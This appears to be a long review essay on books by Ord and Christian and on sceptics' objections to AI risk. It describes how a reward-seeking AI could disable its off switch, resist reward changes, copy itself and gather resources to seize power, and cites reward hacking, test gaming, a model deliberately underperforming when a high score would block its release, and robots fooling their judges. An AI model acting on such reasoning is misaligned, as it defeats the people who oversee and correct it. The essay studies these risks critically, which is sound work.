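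Ord adds that the few researchers working on the problem find it far harder than they expected and are the leading voices of concern. Their views are some evidence of the risk, but people who were already worried were probably more likely to take up the work.

Ord uses two works of fiction to show how a flawed copy of human values could turn out badly: *Brave New World* and *With Folded Hands*, Jack Williamson's story about robots that protect people so thoroughly that people have nothing left to do. He considers such worlds close to a best case, because their builders would at least have been trying to include human values. Other developers may care more about winning wars or making money.

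Ord gives a proper argument that an agent seeking reward would resist being switched off, since it would then earn no more reward. This is Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals, and Russell's about the coffee robot, restated in terms of reward.

A system's incentive to stay switched on depends on how far ahead it plans as well as on how clever it is. Suppose a program earns a point for every hour it works, and in any hour there is a 5% chance that somebody switches it off before it earns the point. If it simply works through a 100-hour job, its expected score is about 19 points. If it spends the first hour disabling the switch and works undisturbed for the other 99, its expected score is about 94, allowing for the chance that somebody switches it off in that first hour. But if the job lasts seven hours or less, its expected score is higher if it leaves the switch alone and works.

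Ord also says that the agent would resist changes to its reward function, because it would then get less of what it currently finds rewarding. This is true of an agent that pursues the things its reward function counts. If the greenhouse program pursues tomatoes, it has reason to stop the grower from rewriting the rule to protect the well, but if it pursues points, it has no reason to object to a new rule that gives them out more freely. Ord's phrase "single-minded preference to maximize its reward" could describe either kind of agent, and he doesn't say which one training would produce.

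Ord considers the objection that nobody would build such a machine after seeing the danger, which he says gets stronger as more researchers accept the risk. He answers with what he calls the unilateralist's curse: when many groups can each act alone, the most optimistic group decides for everyone. If 20 laboratories judge independently, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them goes ahead. Incentives make this worse, because someone who puts the risk at 10% may still take it if they expect to get most of the benefits. A government can sometimes restrain its own companies, but states face the same problem with one another, and Ord thinks compliance with an AI treaty would be even harder to check than compliance with one on bioweapons.

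### Why the machine would not be too stupid to understand

Sceptics sometimes joke that the AI takeover scenario requires a machine smart enough to take over the world but too stupid to see that nobody wants it to. Ord replies that they have misread the scenario, in which the machine deceives us because it has worked out that its goals differ from ours. He says researchers don't know how to build a system that notices the mismatch and then "updates its ultimate values to align with ours" instead of making plans to overcome us.

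This answers the joke well, but a more careful sceptic could say that a training process good enough to produce a machine that understands people so well would probably also give it roughly the right aims. To rule that out, Ord needs his premise that nobody can yet get human values into a reward function, and he gives less support for that premise than for any other. He admits that researchers may patch these problems one by one, or find a kind of AGI in which they don't arise, and says he hopes they will succeed.

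### How a machine without a body could take control

Ord thinks an AI could seize power without robots, and he blames Hollywood for the idea that it would need them. He thinks the words, pictures and sounds it can produce would be enough if they got people to act on its behalf. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan won their wars by talking millions of other people into fighting, not through their own physical strength.

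Ord then sketches one route to control. The system first makes itself hard to remove by keeping copies of itself in many places. It then gathers computing power, money and human helpers by methods criminals already use, until it is about as powerful as a well-funded criminal underworld. Finally, it turns these resources into power over everyone, which Ord says is the more speculative part. He lists several ways this might happen, and the system makes itself more intelligent in only one of them. He offers the sketch as a lower bound, since a much cleverer machine might use methods that people could neither predict nor understand.

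The evidence is strongest for the early stages. Criminals have done all of those things, as Ord says, though he wrote that no AI system of the time could do any of them. No criminal organisation has taken over the world, however, and for the last stage he relies on history, in which individuals have gained a large share of global power and humanity grew from fewer than a million people to dominate the planet. These examples show that power can grow enormously from a small start, but not how quickly a machine could gain it or how many chances people would have to stop it.

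### A slow slide, and a speculative case

Ord concentrates on a seizure of power because he finds it the most plausible existential risk from AI. He also mentions others, including deliberate misuse and "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future", in which people hand over more and more power to AI systems and more and more of the future serves inhuman values. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an authorised, shortened version of these pages, leaves out the slow slide and the reply to the sceptics' joke.

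The book describes the slow slide in a single sentence, but Ord explained it further in a 2025 podcast interview, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* He imagined AI systems that earn their own income and compete with people for jobs. People might get richer, but the machines would get richer faster. If the machines start with 1% of the world's wealth and their holdings grow by 10% a year while people's grow by 2%, the machines own half after about 61 years. By then people are more than three times as rich as at the start, and nobody has seized anything. This scenario doesn't require machines that hide their intentions or resist being switched off.

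Ord calls the case for AI risk "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book", but he argues that a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a solid case for a tiny one. According to a review of the book on the blog Slate Star Codex, the chance that an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth in the next century is below 1 in 150 million. A reader who gives Ord's argument a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and thinks we have a 50% chance of losing control if it is, would still put the risk at 1 in 2,000, more than 75,000 times higher.

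But the same arithmetic applies to any alarming story that someone gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true. Ord therefore looks to the opinions of AI researchers to judge how speculative the case is. He cites a 2016 survey in which many took the risk seriously, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove the risk is real.

Ord traces part of the disagreement to the word "conservative". When Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi first discussed the possibility of an atomic bomb, Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play it down, and Szilard thought it was to assume the bomb would work and take precautions. Ord saw the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Everyone there agreed to make conservative assumptions about AI progress, but half meant that it might be slow and half meant that it might be fast.

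### What language models changed

In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that the book's main scenario, which he credited to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, "doesn't directly apply" to language models. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-players, which learn to beat an opponent whatever the opponent does. Language models start by learning to predict the next word in human-written text. Ord said that such systems are not inherently agents, although people can probably build agents out of them. Laboratories might therefore use non-agent AGI to help make agents safe, or governments might outlaw advanced agents and allow other AI systems.

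The new systems also weaken his premise about human values. Ord estimated that they had read about a trillion words, including novels and textbooks, and probably more academic ethics than he had. He said the challenge had shifted from giving them enough information about ethics to "making them care".

This is a substantial change, because in 2020 he had argued that nobody could yet infer human values from human behaviour, and a machine that has learned from most of what people have written about each other's conduct has gone a long way towards doing that. His point in reply to the joke, that a machine can know what people want without acting on it, still stands. So does his worry about whose values to use, since a trillion words include every side of most arguments.

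Ord's example of a misbehaving language model doesn't fit his 2020 argument very well. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened revenge on a journalist who had written a negative story about it. Ord thought the system was imitating a character who makes threats, not really seeking revenge, though he still found the behaviour alarming. The agent he described in 2020, by contrast, would have kept quiet and waited. He concluded that the changes in AI since the book, taken together, had not clearly raised or lowered the overall risk.

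By the November 2025 interview, Ord thought that language models had become "more like agents again". Companies were now using reinforcement learning to train models that had first learned from human text, giving them tasks with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics. Earlier chatbots had also learned from rewards, based on people's judgements of which reply was better, but Ord said that this only made them think about their next reply. Like the program with a very short job, they gain nothing by disabling their switch. A model that earns its reward after a long series of steps has more reason to look ahead.

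He pointed to models whose written reasoning dwells on how they will be graded, and to models that write programs which pass the visible tests and do nothing else. He also described work on OpenAI's o3 model by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. In some cases, the model was given information that a high score on a certain task would stop its release, and it deliberately did badly. This is close to the concealment in Ord's 2020 argument, although the testers had supplied the reason to conceal.

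In 2020 Ord expected a dangerous machine to hide its plans, and had no reason to think that people could read its thoughts. He told an interviewer that models which reason in plain English are "an absolute gift". He has since gone further, according to Wiblin (2026) in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, and thinks that research which made this reasoning unreadable for a meaningful gain in capability could be among the most harmful ever conducted.

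In the book, the reward function is a flawed copy of what people want. In the 2025 interview, Ord added a problem missing from the book's chain of premises, that a system may also fail to learn the goal it was meant to learn. He illustrated this with the old story of a program that seemed to recognise tanks in photographs but had learned to recognise cloudy weather, because all the pictures with tanks showed cloudy days. He said that this seems never to have happened, though image-recognition systems do sometimes rely on the background. If he is right that systems can learn the wrong goal, even a perfect reward function would not guarantee a safe machine.

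Ord was also less sure that a seizure of power by an AI was the main danger. He listed three other dangers, namely people using AI to seize power, people using its advice to make weapons such as engineered viruses, and the gradual loss of control described above. He said he didn't know which posed the most risk, and that solving one could make another worse. For example, a perfectly obedient AI would not seize power itself, but it would be very useful to a dictator.

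In a July 2026 interview, transcribed in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recalled that researchers working on the value-loading problem had once imagined they would need to give a machine the right values before starting a process that nobody could interrupt. He said Russell was one of the few who predicted that AI would instead learn about values by reading our books, where somebody is judging somebody else on almost every page. People can also now watch a system as it develops and correct it. Ord compared this to planting an unfamiliar tree, which is much easier to keep alive if you can check its leaves every day than if you have to build a machine that waters it correctly from the start.

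But unlike a tree, an AI model could pretend to be healthy. Ord warned in the same interview that if one model in a series were scheming, it would have an incentive to build its own objectives into the models it helped create.

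## The Alignment Problem: Christian's case from machine-learning practice

Christian mostly tells stories, whereas Russell and Ord each argue towards a conclusion. When he started full-time work on *The Alignment Problem* in 2016, he thought that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had already raised the alarm about the distant future, and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* about algorithms already in use. He wanted to describe what researchers were doing in response. In *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said he had tried to sidestep the debate by telling readers "a bunch of stories", so that by the end they would have reached the conclusion on their own.

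The book's stories come from two research communities, one worried about advanced AI and the other about unfair decisions by ordinary software. Christian suspected that both were working on the same problem of getting machine-learning systems to do what people want, from a parole formula with six numbers to a language model with 100 billion. About half the people he tried this idea on disagreed. The book depends on the idea, because a reader who doesn't see the connection will learn a lot about biased parole scores but find little reason to fear an uncontrollable machine.

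### Predictions, actions and values

The book has nine chapters in three parts. In "Prophecy", programs make predictions from examples. In "Agency", programs act, and designers steer them with rewards. In "Normativity", designers can't write down what they want, so programs have to learn it from people. Rohin Shah (2020) points out in his review of the book that the first two parts are partly about building systems that achieve their objectives, while the last is about building systems that achieve our objectives.

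A prediction can be accurate and still dangerous to act on. In a story from the book that Shah quotes at length, a program learned from hospital records which pneumonia patients were likely to survive. It produced the rule that patients with asthma were low-risk and could go home. Doctors explained that the pattern was probably real, because they considered asthma so serious that they admitted these patients immediately, often to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. A hospital that followed the rule would have taken that care away. Rich Caruana, who had trained a neural network on the same data, realised that it must have learned the same rule, but nobody could see it in the network. Twenty years later, using a model that people could read, he found that it also treated chest pain, heart disease and being over 100 as lowering a patient's risk.

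### Analogies in word embeddings

Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words. A program such as word2vec goes through a huge amount of text and adjusts each word's numbers so that they help predict the words around it. Words used in similar ways end up with similar numbers, and some differences in meaning become numerical differences that one can add and subtract. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result whose nearest word is "queen". The same steps starting from "doctor" give "nurse".

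This sum looks slightly worse than it is, because the usual software excludes words in the question from its results, so it could not have returned "doctor". Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Boston University and Microsoft Research ran a fairer test in 2016, using embeddings trained on Google News articles. They had a program generate 150 pairs of words that differed roughly as "she" differs from "he", and asked ten crowd workers to judge each pair. At least half the workers called 72 of the 150 pairs appropriate, such as queen and king, and at least half called 29 (19%) stereotypes, such as sewing and carpentry.

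Bolukbasi's group then found the direction in the numbers that separates words like "she" from words like "he", and removed it from words that ought to be neutral. The share of stereotyped pairs fell to 6%. Christian explains the method clearly enough that the blogger Bayesian Investor, in *The Alignment Problem* (2021), thought he could mostly work out how to do it himself. But the corrected system treated "grandmothered in" as just as good as "grandfathered in", and somebody still had to decide which words to correct. For example, "rabbi" has a gender in Orthodox Judaism but not in Reform Judaism.

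The stereotypes helped the program meet its objective, which was to predict words. The trouble starts when somebody uses the same numbers to sort job applications. This is a mild case of objective misspecification, in which the objective suited one purpose and people used the result for another.

### COMPAS, and measures of fairness that conflict

COMPAS is commercial software that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and some American courts use it. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high risk score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score.

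Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its scores meant the same thing for everybody. This was roughly true. Among the defendants labelled higher-risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides had calculated correctly, but no adjustment to the score could have satisfied both.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. Suppose also that the software correctly predicts 60% of the future reoffenders in each group.

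| | Group A | Group B, if the label means the same | Group B, if false alarms are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Other people labelled high-risk | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| High-risk labels that prove right | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

If a high-risk label is right 60% of the time in both groups, a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get one as a harmless person in group B. If harmless people in both groups are equally likely to get the label, it is right 60% of the time in group A but only 27% of the time in group B.

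The general formula takes one line to derive. Let *p* be the share of a group who will reoffend, *c* the share of those whom the software catches, and *v* the share of high-risk labels that prove right. The software labels *cp* of the group correctly, so it must label *cp*(1 − *v*)/*v* of them wrongly. Dividing by the 1 − *p* who will not reoffend gives the rate of false alarms:

false alarms = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

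If *v* and *c* are the same for two groups and *p* is not, the false alarm rates must differ, unless the software makes no false alarms (*v* = 1) or catches nobody (*c* = 0). In ProPublica's data, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula at about the same time as Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in general. Their fairness conditions can all hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

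Hiding race from the software does not help. *[Book Review] "The Alignment Problem" by Brian Christian*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the computer scientist Moritz Hardt in the book as saying that "fairness through blindness doesn't work". Many other facts about a person correlate with race, so removing the column leaves most of the information in place, and anyone who wants to correct for race needs to know it. Black and white Americans also report using marijuana at similar rates, but police arrest Black users far more often. A program trained on arrests will therefore overrate the risk of Black users even if its data do not include race. The reviewer still preferred a biased program to a biased judge, because people can inspect a program and correct it.

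In Russell's story, King Midas could have had what he wanted if he had worded his wish better. This case adds a different problem, because no objective, however carefully written, can satisfy both kinds of fairness, and somebody has to decide which to give up.

### The boat that never finished the race

The programs in the first part of the book only produce scores, and people decide how to use the scores. The second part is about reinforcement learning, where a program's actions change the data it receives next.

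In December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent they had trained on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Players understand that the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

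This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward by a route the designers did not intend. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that every researcher has a stash of such stories. His favourite is about a group of Danish researchers in the 1990s who trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. The program would rarely get there by chance, so they gave it small rewards for moving towards the goal. They came back after a long weekend to find it riding in circles as fast as it could. Suppose the program earns one point for each metre it moves towards a distant goal. A circle 10 metres across earns 10 points on the way towards the goal and loses nothing on the way back, so 100 laps earn as much as riding a kilometre to the destination, and the program can keep circling. If it also loses a point for each metre it moves away, each lap earns nothing.

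In the 1990s, Russell helped work out the general rule that designers should reward an agent for the state it is in rather than for its actions. The rule prevents circling only if the designers have chosen the right goal. It would not have helped OpenAI, because the boat's goal was a high score and it achieved one.

In this part, Christian also tells a story that makes the same point about competence as Russell's slide. David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a world of creatures that ate, hid from predators and reproduced. Each creature inherited a reward function from its parent, with random changes, and used it to learn during its lifetime. After seven million time steps, most of the successful creatures had learned to like being near trees, where they were safe. But as a creature got better at getting what it liked, it stopped leaving the trees and starved. This happened only after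 the creatures had reproduced, so evolution never removed the flaw. Some creatures also liked food only if it lay to the north, and when the researchers corrected this, they became so good at eating that they ate themselves to death.

Nobody had written those reward functions by hand. Shah links the story to "inner alignment", the problem that a system may learn the wrong goal, which Ord added to his own argument in 2025. Shah also says that the connections to the long-term argument "aren't always explicit" in the chapters on agency, though a knowledgeable reader can make them. This is a weakness in a book for general readers, most of whom will take the trees as a curious story about simulated animals. Shah still enjoyed the book a great deal, chiefly for its history of the ideas. He did not judge how dangerous it makes advanced AI look.

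### Learning by imitation

If designers can't write a safe reward function, a machine might copy people instead. In the early 1990s, Dean Pomerleau, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small neural network to steer a military Hummer by showing it how he steered. The network ran on a computer with about a tenth of the power of the first Apple Watch. Early one Sunday, it steered for two hours between Pittsburgh and Lake Erie, though it did not control the accelerator or brakes or change lanes.

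A machine that copies people fails when it makes a mistake they would not make. If the car drifts to an odd angle, it is in a situation the driver never demonstrated, so it makes a worse mistake. An imitator that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error at each step and never recovers will spend an average of about 368 steps off course on a drive of 1,000 steps. If it recovers at once from each error, the average is one. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, also at Carnegie Mellon, found a way to teach recovery by passing control back and forth at random between the person and the machine, so that the person can show the machine how to get out of the trouble it gets into.

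Imitation also copies what people would rather leave behind, such as a company's hiring decisions from the 1990s.

### The backflip

Inverse reinforcement learning, the older technique behind Russell's assistance games, can avoid copying people's mistakes. Christian describes a Stanford system that inferred what a human pilot was trying to do from attempts at stunts with a radio-controlled helicopter, then flew the stunts better than the pilot could. The system still needed a person to attempt the stunts first.

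In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind removed that requirement. They wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, which the researchers could neither demonstrate nor easily describe in numbers, though anyone would recognise one. Their method has three parts that run at the same time:

1. The robot moves, at first at random, and a person sees two video clips of it, each a second or two long. The person says which looks more like a backflip.
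2. A neural network called the reward predictor learns to give each moment of movement a number, so that the clips people preferred get higher totals.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the robot to earn as much of this predicted reward as it can, which produces new clips to compare.

The reward predictor estimates the chance that the person prefers clip A to clip B as e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*), where *a* and *b* are the clips' total predicted rewards. With totals of 2 and 1, that is 73%. If the person picks B, training lowers the predicted rewards for what happened in A and raises them for what happened in B.

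The robot could do backflips and land upright after about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. It had practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, so the person had seen around 1% of what it did. OpenAI also spent two hours hand-writing a reward function for backflips, and the resulting backflip was less graceful.

This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on people's judgements of which of its outputs is better. Companies later used it to turn language models into chatbots. Christian finds the experiment very encouraging because the system learned from only 900 answers of "this one" or "that one", which together contain less information than a short text message. The people who ran it had told him they did not expect it to work. He also recognises that the method would be hard to extend, because it is much harder, he said, to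 compare two imaginary front pages of the *New York Times* from 2030 and say which portrays a happier world.

People's behaviour can also mislead a machine about what they want. Christian knows someone with an alcohol addiction whose phone kept showing them pictures of alcohol because they stared at such pictures. He suggests a rule that would let users see and correct the preferences a company's model attributes to them. Bayesian Investor thought such a rule would force companies to use cruder models, which might not help the addict either.

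### Machines that know when they are unsure

The chapter on uncertainty overlaps with Russell's discussion of assistance games and also covers how a machine can detect that it doesn't recognize what it is looking at. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road. Its software alternated between classifying her as a cyclist and as a pedestrian, and each time it recalculated her path from the beginning. A human driver who kept changing their mind like this would have braked. As far as Christian understood, the training data contained no people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

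Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani found a way to measure a neural network's uncertainty with little computation. They run the network repeatedly, switching off random parts each time. If nearly all the runs give the same answer, it is probably sound, but if they split evenly between cyclist and pedestrian, a self-driving car should slow down.

A machine can be unsure about its reward function in a similar way. In inverse reward design, a method from Russell's group at Berkeley, the machine treats the reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. The greenhouse program would infer that its grower had probably never considered a schedule that used ten times the water, and would check with her before trying it.

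Other researchers penalise a machine for large side effects, which are surprisingly hard to define. In a joke from the field, an AI told to cure cancer with as little impact as possible cures the patient and then kills them, since they would have died anyway. Alex Turner proposes picking a few goals at random and checking whether the machine could still achieve them after the action it is considering, since an action such as emptying a well rules out many goals. The method has worked in small simulated worlds, but Christian says it is far from obvious how to make it work in the real one.

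### From biased software to existential risk

Christian deliberately opened with the familiar harms, which he described to Wiblin and Harris as an "on-ramp" for readers who had never thought about the safety of self-driving cars, let alone AGI. Once readers accept that a program can send someone to jail because it learned from the wrong data, he can move the story a little into the future and let them imagine something similar but worse. He also thought that the field could stop using thought experiments like the paperclip maximizer, because it now had plenty of real failures to point to. The book mostly leaves readers to decide whether failures of this kind are evidence about far more capable machines.

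*The Alignment Problem* (Christian, 2020) advertises "ethical and potentially existential risks" but gives little space to the existential ones. Christian reports that a growing number of people in the field believe that carelessness with AI "is literally how the world will end", and does not say whether he agrees. Bayesian Investor found it hard to tell how serious Christian thinks the threat is. Publishers Weekly's short trade review (2020) praises him for insisting that the conclusions "need not be grim" and does not mention catastrophe, which a review of *Human Compatible* or of Ord's chapter could hardly have left out.

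Christian told Wiblin that he expected a "slow takeoff", in which advanced AI would arrive gradually and look much like present machine learning. He thought researchers were more or less up to the task of aligning the systems of 2021. He felt closest to the overall view of Amodei, who was then leaving OpenAI and now heads Anthropic. Christian did not share the view, common at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that abilities might jump suddenly and that nobody could make current methods safe. But he wanted several hundred people to work on that possibility instead of 20 or 30. He had less patience with people who thought the whole subject was a distraction. If they were right, he said, society would have wasted a few tens of millions of dollars on insurance.

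Christian's most pessimistic remarks were about society. He thinks of climate change and inequality as alignment problems, in which people pursued a target such as quarterly profit or GDP that roughly matched what they cared about, and kept pursuing it until it no longer did. The book's closing pages warn that people may lose control of events to simplified models of the world as well as to AI. For example, if a car that doesn't recognise jaywalkers kills some of them and the rest stop jaywalking, the model's assumption that nobody jaywalks becomes correct. Wiblin objected that everybody already knows that profit leaves out the climate, and that the problem persists because some groups gain from it and the others can't coordinate. Christian agreed, and said that AGI would probably have to cope with the same politics. He had planned a tenth chapter on how to combine the preferences of people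 who disagree, but he ran out of time and space, and the book was already about 18 months late.

### Deception, and Christian's later work

*The Alignment Problem* mentions Bostrom's treacherous turn only a few times, and briefly. Christian explained why in the 80,000 Hours interview. To lie, a system has to know what is true, know what its listener believes, and want the listener to believe something else. He thought an earlier stage, which he called bullshit, would come first, when a system says whatever works, whether or not it is true. He was more worried about bullshit "for now", though he expected deception eventually.

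In his example, OpenAI wanted a robot to move an object to a certain place, but the robot moved it somewhere that only looked right from the camera's angle. OpenAI had reported a similar case alongside the backflip, in which a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object placed itself between the object and the camera, so the person judging the clips thought it had succeeded. The robots learned this behaviour without working out how to fool anybody, because the people judging rewarded what looked right and their judgements did not distinguish it from what was right.

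Christian expected a "long slog" through failures like this before deception became a serious concern. In 2025, Ord described OpenAI's o3 as deliberately doing badly on a test. If that counts as deception, the slog was shorter than Christian expected. Christian also hoped that people could catch a lying machine in ways that don't work on a human suspect. They can ask a language model a question, return it to its earlier state, ask a different question and compare the answers. They can also try to read its internal workings, although he thought the tools for this were about five years behind the most capable models.

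Christian handed in the manuscript in October 2019, and it concentrates on word embeddings rather than the larger language models that followed. He said in 2021 that he would write more about the larger models if he were starting again. GPT-3 had also made him doubt how well a common scenario in the research, including Russell's, fits the real world. In that scenario a human builds a robot to help her, but GPT-3's users had not built it and could not retrain it, and OpenAI could cut off their access at any time.

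Christian has since taken up research himself. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Brian Christian* lists affiliations with the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford and Russell's centre at Berkeley. In 2025 he and four colleagues examined reward models, which serve the same purpose in training language models as the reward predictor did in training the backflip. They had ten publicly available models score every possible one-token answer (a token is a word or part of a word) to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Scores differed considerably between models trained for similar purposes. The models tended to overrate common words, and their scores depended on how the researchers framed the question. Some also gave low scores to words for particular groups of people, possibly as a side effect of training the models to avoid harmful answers.

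## The sceptics' case against the books

The best-known critics of these books mainly criticised Russell, who published first and put the argument most bluntly. Several worked in the field, including Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, who had developed the forerunner of the neural networks inside AlphaGo, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. Steven Pinker is a psychologist at Harvard, and Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist who was then at Portland State University. They and others raised four separate objections, and a good answer to one often doesn't address the others.

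### Understanding what people want

In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argues that stories in which a machine grants a wish too literally, as the god did for King Midas, are self-refuting. They assume that engineers who could build an all-powerful machine would give it control of the world without testing it, and that a machine able to rewire brains would make elementary mistakes about what people mean. Pinker thinks a clever machine wouldn't be so literal-minded, because working out a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence. He says that only a robot in a television comedy would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting the lamp.

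Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, both of New York University, took a similar view in *Rebooting AI*, which came out a month before *Human Compatible*. According to a short review by McLaughlin (2019), they think programmers could give general instructions, such as not to injure a human being, to machines that understood time, space and causality. Davis (2014) had already disputed Bostrom's view that ethical behaviour is especially hard to build into a machine, in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*.

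The roboticist Rodney Brooks said that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing people. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article adapted from his book, Russell agrees that the machine may well understand these problems, but replies that if its goals leave them out, they "are none of its concern."

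Russell, like Ord in his reply to the joke about the stupid superintelligence, distinguishes understanding what people want from being motivated by it. A con artist, for example, has to know what his victim hopes for, and he can take more from her if he understands her better.

Pinker accepts the principle behind this reply. In a podcast debate with Russell, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he said that what you want and how to get it are logically independent questions. He uses this to argue that a clever machine needn't want to dominate anyone. But by the same principle, it needn't want to do what we meant either. Russell complained that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as we would like.

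A better version of Pinker's point is that engineers would build machines to do what people mean, and greater intelligence would make the machines better at it. Russell wants such machines too, but he doesn't share Pinker's assumption that engineers are already on course to build them.

Mitchell (2019) raises an objection that is harder to answer. Her *New York Times* essay, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, takes up Russell's example of a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by reducing the human population to zero. She thinks nobody could insert such an objective into a generally intelligent machine. In her view, the machine's objectives would develop along with the rest of its intelligence, through living in human society, and it would pursue them with the common sense, values and social judgment "without which general intelligence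 cannot exist".

The example of con artists doesn't answer this objection, because Mitchell denies that anyone can build general intelligence first and choose its goals separately. Russell thinks this is possible because reinforcement learning algorithms accept any reward signal. He adds that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. That is true of today's cars, but it doesn't show what would happen in a system as general as a person. Mitchell acknowledges that she has no proof either.

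Language models are some evidence for her view, since they got much of their generality from human writing. That is closer to her picture of a mind growing up inside a culture than to somebody typing in a goal. But her conclusion is too comforting, because plenty of tyrants have had common sense and understood social life. A machine that developed its objectives as people do might be about as safe as a person, and a person with far more power than everyone else isn't very safe.

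She also doubts that a machine could combine human flexibility with a computer's speed and precision. Douglas Hofstadter, whose 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* she cites, asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". People can't use their own neurons directly to add up a bill, even though those neurons constantly perform complex calculations. Early language models supported Hofstadter's guess, since they got long multiplications wrong despite running on extremely fast chips. But developers could give the models a calculator, so this limit is unlikely to protect anyone for long.

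In his October 2019 review of *Human Compatible* for *Nature*, David Leslie criticised Russell's use of the word "intelligence". He thought Russell reduced it to skill at achieving objectives, then came close to admitting that this definition was inadequate. Leslie struggled to see any intelligence in Russell's hypothetical household robot that roasts the cat to feed a hungry child.

Leslie has a point about the definition of intelligence, but Russell's argument depends on it less than Leslie supposes. Russell notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so nobody can rank the two species on a single scale, but this doesn't protect chimpanzees from people. If a machine is better than people at the skills that decide a conflict, it doesn't matter whether it deserves to be called intelligent.

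### The quarrel over the coffee robot

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 26 September 2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". Animals have a survival instinct because evolution favoured those that had one. Machines haven't evolved by natural selection, so they need no such instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They noted that orangutans are among the cleverest animals, yet live largely alone, and the females don't seek dominance.

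LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, and Russell soon joined the comments. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, also joined and tried to mediate. A LessWrong contributor preserved the thread as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

Russell offered a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose she would switch it off in 1 run out of 100. The robot then delivers the coffee 99 times out of 100 if it leaves her alone, and every time if it presses the button. Its reward includes no penalty for pressing the button, so the best policy is to press it, even though Russell had put in no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

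Zador replied that people retaliate. If attacking the human carries a 5% chance that somebody stops the robot before it delivers the coffee, attacking succeeds only 95% of the time, so the robot should leave her alone. If the robot is all-powerful, it has countless gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Zador compared killing the human to solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with *X* = 642 and *Y* = −638, which works but isn't a likely answer. Russell pointed out that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off.

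Zador is right that retaliation protects people as long as they can punish interference, but a more capable machine could avoid punishment more easily.

Russell's reply succeeds on the original question, since a machine doesn't need an evolved instinct to have a reason to stay switched on. Pinker's counterexamples don't change this. He said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, but the phone isn't planning anything. He also mentioned the bee that dies when it stings, but its death serves its goal of helping the colony, and Russell's robot would also sacrifice itself if that were the best way to deliver the coffee. LeCun is also right that the robot's interest in self-preservation vanishes once the coffee arrives.

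The toy problem shows that a motive can exist, but not how often a real system would act on it. LeCun thought such derived motives were much weaker than hard-wired ones, and Russell's example doesn't refute that. Alex Turner, whose measure of side effects appears in Christian's book, later argued in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* (written as TurnTrout) that both sides should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that a system learns to seek it.

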